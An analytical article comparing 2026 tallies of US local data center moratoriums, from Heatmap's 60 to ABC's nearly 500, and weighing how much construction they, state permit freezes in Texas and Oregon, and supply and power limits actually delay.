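The "more than 60" figure in May's headlines came from Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, published early in the year, and was already out of date. Bommarito's inventory had reached 222 in April. The Information published *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* in June, and ABC 10 News published *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) in October. Route Fifty reported that the National League of Cities, which represents city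 governments, published a much lower number in August.

| Source | Date (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Early in the year | More than 60 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or restrictive ordinance |
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Individual measures, including proposals and a few that cover only solar, wind or batteries |
| The Information | June | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent bans or moratoriums since 2023 |
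| National League of Cities | August | 76 | Local governments that adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban |
| ABC 10 News | October | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban |

Of the 222 moratoriums on the Bommarito project's website, 148 were in force, 50 had ended and 24 were only pending or proposed. Governments had therefore adopted 198, fewer than Bommarito's abstract implies when it describes the 222 as communities that "have enacted" moratoriums. The 198 came from a little over 180 local jurisdictions and a few states. A county that lets one moratorium lapse and later passes another, as Leavenworth County did, counts twice. About 207 of the 222 mention data centers.

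The League's total is low because its list is incomplete, as Route Fifty acknowledged. The list included only three permanent bans nationwide, at about the time activists counted 93 in New Jersey alone.

Some sources also repeat old figures. McGuireWoods wrote that by August 2026 more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, "blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects". Bommarito traces the $64 billion to an estimate from early 2025, before most of these measures existed.

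A single series is a better guide to growth than these totals, which in date order would misleadingly show moratoriums falling from 300 to 76 over the summer. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, charted an updated version of Bommarito's data, in which governments passed 8 moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. Better searching may explain some of that increase, but surely not most of it.

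The same series suggests that October's total of nearly 500 is plausible. Adding June's 173 to the 198 adopted by April gives 371, without counting May or anything after June. Davis and Olson's figure of "more than 300 local moratoriums" was therefore probably well below the true number by the end of October. By early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to E&E News.

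### What the texts leave out

Bommarito also analyzed how officials drafted 348 moratorium texts:

- **Definitions.** 59 percent do not define the use they pause. About 20 percent define it by what the building does, 14 percent group data centers with related uses such as cryptocurrency mining, and 7.5 percent set a size threshold.
- **Exemptions.** 77 percent contain none. Only 9 percent expressly exempt approved projects, and 6 percent exempt data centers that are already operating.
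- **Findings.** 25 percent give no findings to justify the pause, and 24 percent give detailed ones.
- **End dates.** 13.5 percent end on a set date or when new rules pass, whichever comes first, which Bommarito considers the safest design. About 8 percent have no end date.

These percentages are approximate. According to *Data*, the guide to the project's files, a language model extracted the clauses, and the 348 texts are those where the extraction had a confidence score of at least 0.4. Some of the texts are meeting minutes or motions, which may leave out a definition that appears in the full ordinance. The sample also includes some solar and battery pauses, but 83 percent of it concerns data centers.

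Still, the pattern fits the Ohio townships, where Ravenna's trustees paused "any new Data Center" without defining one.

State law usually protects vested projects whether or not the local text mentions them, so the three-quarters of pauses that lack exemptions do not necessarily stop projects already under construction. A town that leaves out exemptions is more likely to be sued than to stop such a project.

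### Why 21 GW became 2.3

A moratorium delays a project only if the project is within the town's boundaries and needs the paused approval before the moratorium ends. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, checked projects individually to see which would be delayed.

*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that in September the firm found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local restrictions and estimated that only 1.5 GW of it faced delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the paused approval until later. By mid-October the estimate had grown to about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11 percent, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October figures leave out a state freeze on permits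 in Texas.

Charlotte's pause applied to 3 MW of data center capacity and exempted more than 700 MW. Getting from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A developer still waiting for a grid connection may also lose nothing from a six-month pause on building permits.

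However, SemiAnalysis leaves projects it considers unlikely out of its construction timelines, so the audit may not count a moratorium that kills an early proposal as a delay. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed Maine's vetoed moratorium because the state had less than 5 MW planned. But the bill applied only to data centers above 20 MW, and Governor Mills vetoed it over one already under way in Jay, which the firm's figure seems to have missed. An audit of known projects also leaves out those that developers never proposed because a town had paused applications.

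The 2.3 GW figure is therefore a good estimate of how much advanced construction local pauses were delaying in October, but it probably understates their effect on what companies will build in the 2030s.

### Blocked, delayed, canceled and stranded

Other trackers report much larger numbers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, as blocked or delayed between January and March. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations in all of 2025 and, according to Reason, 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

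Data Center Watch's total of 75 and Heatmap's total of 20 cover the same three months and can both be right, because Heatmap counted only canceled projects, while Data Center Watch also counted delayed ones, many of which may still open. Both totals are also compatible with SemiAnalysis's count of three delayed projects, since a town can reject a rezoning without having a moratorium, and many canceled projects were too early in development for SemiAnalysis to have expected them to open soon. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that nearly all the well-known withdrawals and rejected rezonings involved projects with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid.

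Data Center Watch's total fell by 40 percent in the second quarter, even though moratoriums surged at the end of it, in June. If moratoriums were the main reason projects stopped, the total should probably have risen. There may be a lag, but many of the new pauses also had no projects to stop. In its September briefing, Data Center Watch reported that governments were increasingly acting before anyone had proposed a project. A pause in a township with no applications raises Bommarito's count without raising the number of blocked projects. Similarly, Knuhtsen and colleagues' model had no data centers beyond the early stage in four Indiana counties with moratoriums.

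The investment research firm Bernstein's figure of 38 GW "stranded" is the hardest claim to reconcile with the audit. The website Live in the Future treats the 38 GW as capacity delayed by local opposition and compares its cost with the $700 billion that companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. It concludes that local opposition is delaying "more than half the annual capital allocation", which implies a cost of about $10 billion per gigawatt. But companies would have built 38 GW over several years, so comparing its full cost with one year's spending exaggerates the share.

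The 38 GW can't measure the effect of moratoriums on the projects SemiAnalysis tracks, because only 21 GW of those were in moratorium areas at all. It could be a fair total if it also covers early-stage proposals and projects facing lawsuits, refusals or protests elsewhere. (By coincidence, Tom's Hardware also gives 38 GW as the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027, which is nearly the opposite of stranded.)

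### Refusals, late equipment and power

Some projects described earlier ended without a moratorium in place. Beale withdrew from Gardner, Kansas, which never passed one, and New Mexico Tech ended its talks with Green Data a week before Socorro County's moratorium. Howell Township, Michigan, had a moratorium when its developers withdrew, but they had already lost two planning votes. A tracker could reasonably list all three projects as stopped by local opposition, but a moratorium helped stop at most one of them.

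The clearest example of a large delay without a moratorium is Project Jupiter, the $165 billion campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle plans to use. Its developers applied for air permits for two gas-fired power systems, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators found that one could emit 521 tons. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and pushed back their decision. In late April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The state had refused in March to let the gas pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Opponents used ordinary permit procedures to slow the project at several of these steps.

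Other delays have little to do with local opposition. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data center in four months. It took 10 or 11, because suppliers were late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment was slower than expected.

Supply problems were also the main reason given for the delays in a widely repeated claim from April. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* cited a Bloomberg report that companies would probably delay or cancel between a third and a half of the US data centers planned for 2026. By that account, only 5 GW of the 12 to 16 GW planned was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the 5 GW figure, saying that satellite images show the two largest cloud companies alone building more than that. Either way, the claim is not evidence of what moratoriums did.

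Power is probably a tighter limit than zoning nationally. SemiAnalysis expects new US data center capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. It expects well over half of the capacity that opens from 2028 to rely on its own power plants because the grid is not growing fast enough. But many projects waiting for grid connections will never be built. In April, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, almost five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of data center demand there to be "phantom". Blocking one of these projects does not reduce what companies will build.

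### State freezes could stop more

Local pauses have so far had little visible effect on national construction. Barkin and colleagues expected 33.8 GW to open in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets, with roughly three-quarters already under construction. (They also forecast more than 50 GW worldwide. Davis and Olson repeat that number in a passage about US development, where readers could take it for the national figure.)

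A state can stop much more because it controls permits that nearly every large project needs. SemiAnalysis estimates that New York's order delayed nearly 1 GW. On October 9, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027. Texas had already paused grid connections, and on September 21 it also froze permits from its environmental agency, so developers could no longer avoid the grid pause by building their own gas plants.

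Barkin and colleagues expect the country to add 62.2 GW in 2028. Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of that, or about 18 GW, which is eight times the capacity they thought local pauses were delaying. A short freeze would do little harm, and Governor Abbott could reopen permitting once ERCOT finishes its audit, which it aims to do by December 10.

But the freeze may well last longer. Abbott's challenger, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium until the legislature passed protections for communities and ratepayers. Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, reports that Democrats won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia on November 3, the same day voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. The permit freeze will have lasted about eight months if it continues until the Texas legislative session ends on May 31, and almost a year if it continues until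 new laws take effect in late summer.

### Do the projects move elsewhere?

Nobody seems to have systematically tracked where developers go after a town rejects them. In one documented case, Green Data turned to Spaceport America after its Socorro plan failed.

In the six months to June, while hundreds of moratoriums were passing, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for year-end North American capacity by about 1 percent for the large cloud companies' own buildings and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. The changes may have been small because companies moved projects to places with fewer restrictions, or because the moratoriums mostly affected projects that would not have opened in 2026 anyway. Six months is too short to tell which explanation is right.

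How much construction a ban stops also depends on where it is. Most permanent bans are probably in metropolitan areas, if only because New Jersey has so many and the federal government classifies every county there as metropolitan, but these areas include very different places. Jersey City and Asbury Park have little room for a hyperscale campus, so their bans displace few large projects. Monroe and Andover had open land and interested developers, so their bans could send real projects elsewhere.

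### Is a pause a form of oversight?

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has criticized moratoriums, arguing that a pause alone is not oversight. Halting applications does not measure water use or reduce noise from cooling fans. When the pause ends, the town has the same powers as before unless it has used the time to write rules.

Some towns and counties have replaced temporary restrictions with new rules. Social Circle, Georgia, passed a 90-day pause in September 2025, extended it once, and replaced it in January 2026 with a requirement for special use permits. Coweta County, also in Georgia, replaced its 180-day pause with a permanent ordinance in December 2025. The best example in Bommarito's paper is East Wenatchee, Washington, which adopted interim controls on cryptocurrency mines in March 2018 because of their electricity use, noise and fire risk. The city held workshops,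 consulted the local utility, and in 2019 adopted permanent standards that dealt with those problems without banning the mines.

Other pauses ended without any replacement rules that Bommarito could find. For example, Douglas County and Troup County, both in Georgia, let 90-day moratoriums expire in 2025. In an earlier sample of 98 measures, Bommarito counted 17 extensions. Governments had adopted 198 measures by April 2026. Only 50 of those had ended, some because they expired or were rescinded, so at most 50 had led to permanent rules. Most of the pauses were only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how many will fail to produce permanent rules.

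A town that does not pause development first may lose the chance to oversee a project, which is the best reply to Brookings. Loudoun County wrote stricter rules in 2025 without a moratorium and exempted 23 data centers already in development. Cloverleaf submitted its project between Leavenworth County's two moratoriums.

This reply is convincing where the zoning allows data centers by right and a developer is ready to apply. It is weaker in places like Lowell Township and Reno, where officials could already refuse or attach conditions to a project. It also depends on the town studying the issue and writing rules, and about 35 percent of the texts Bommarito analyzed include no stated intention to study anything. Even a town that finishes its rules will need staff to check the water meters and measure the noise after the data center opens, and a longer moratorium does not provide that staff.
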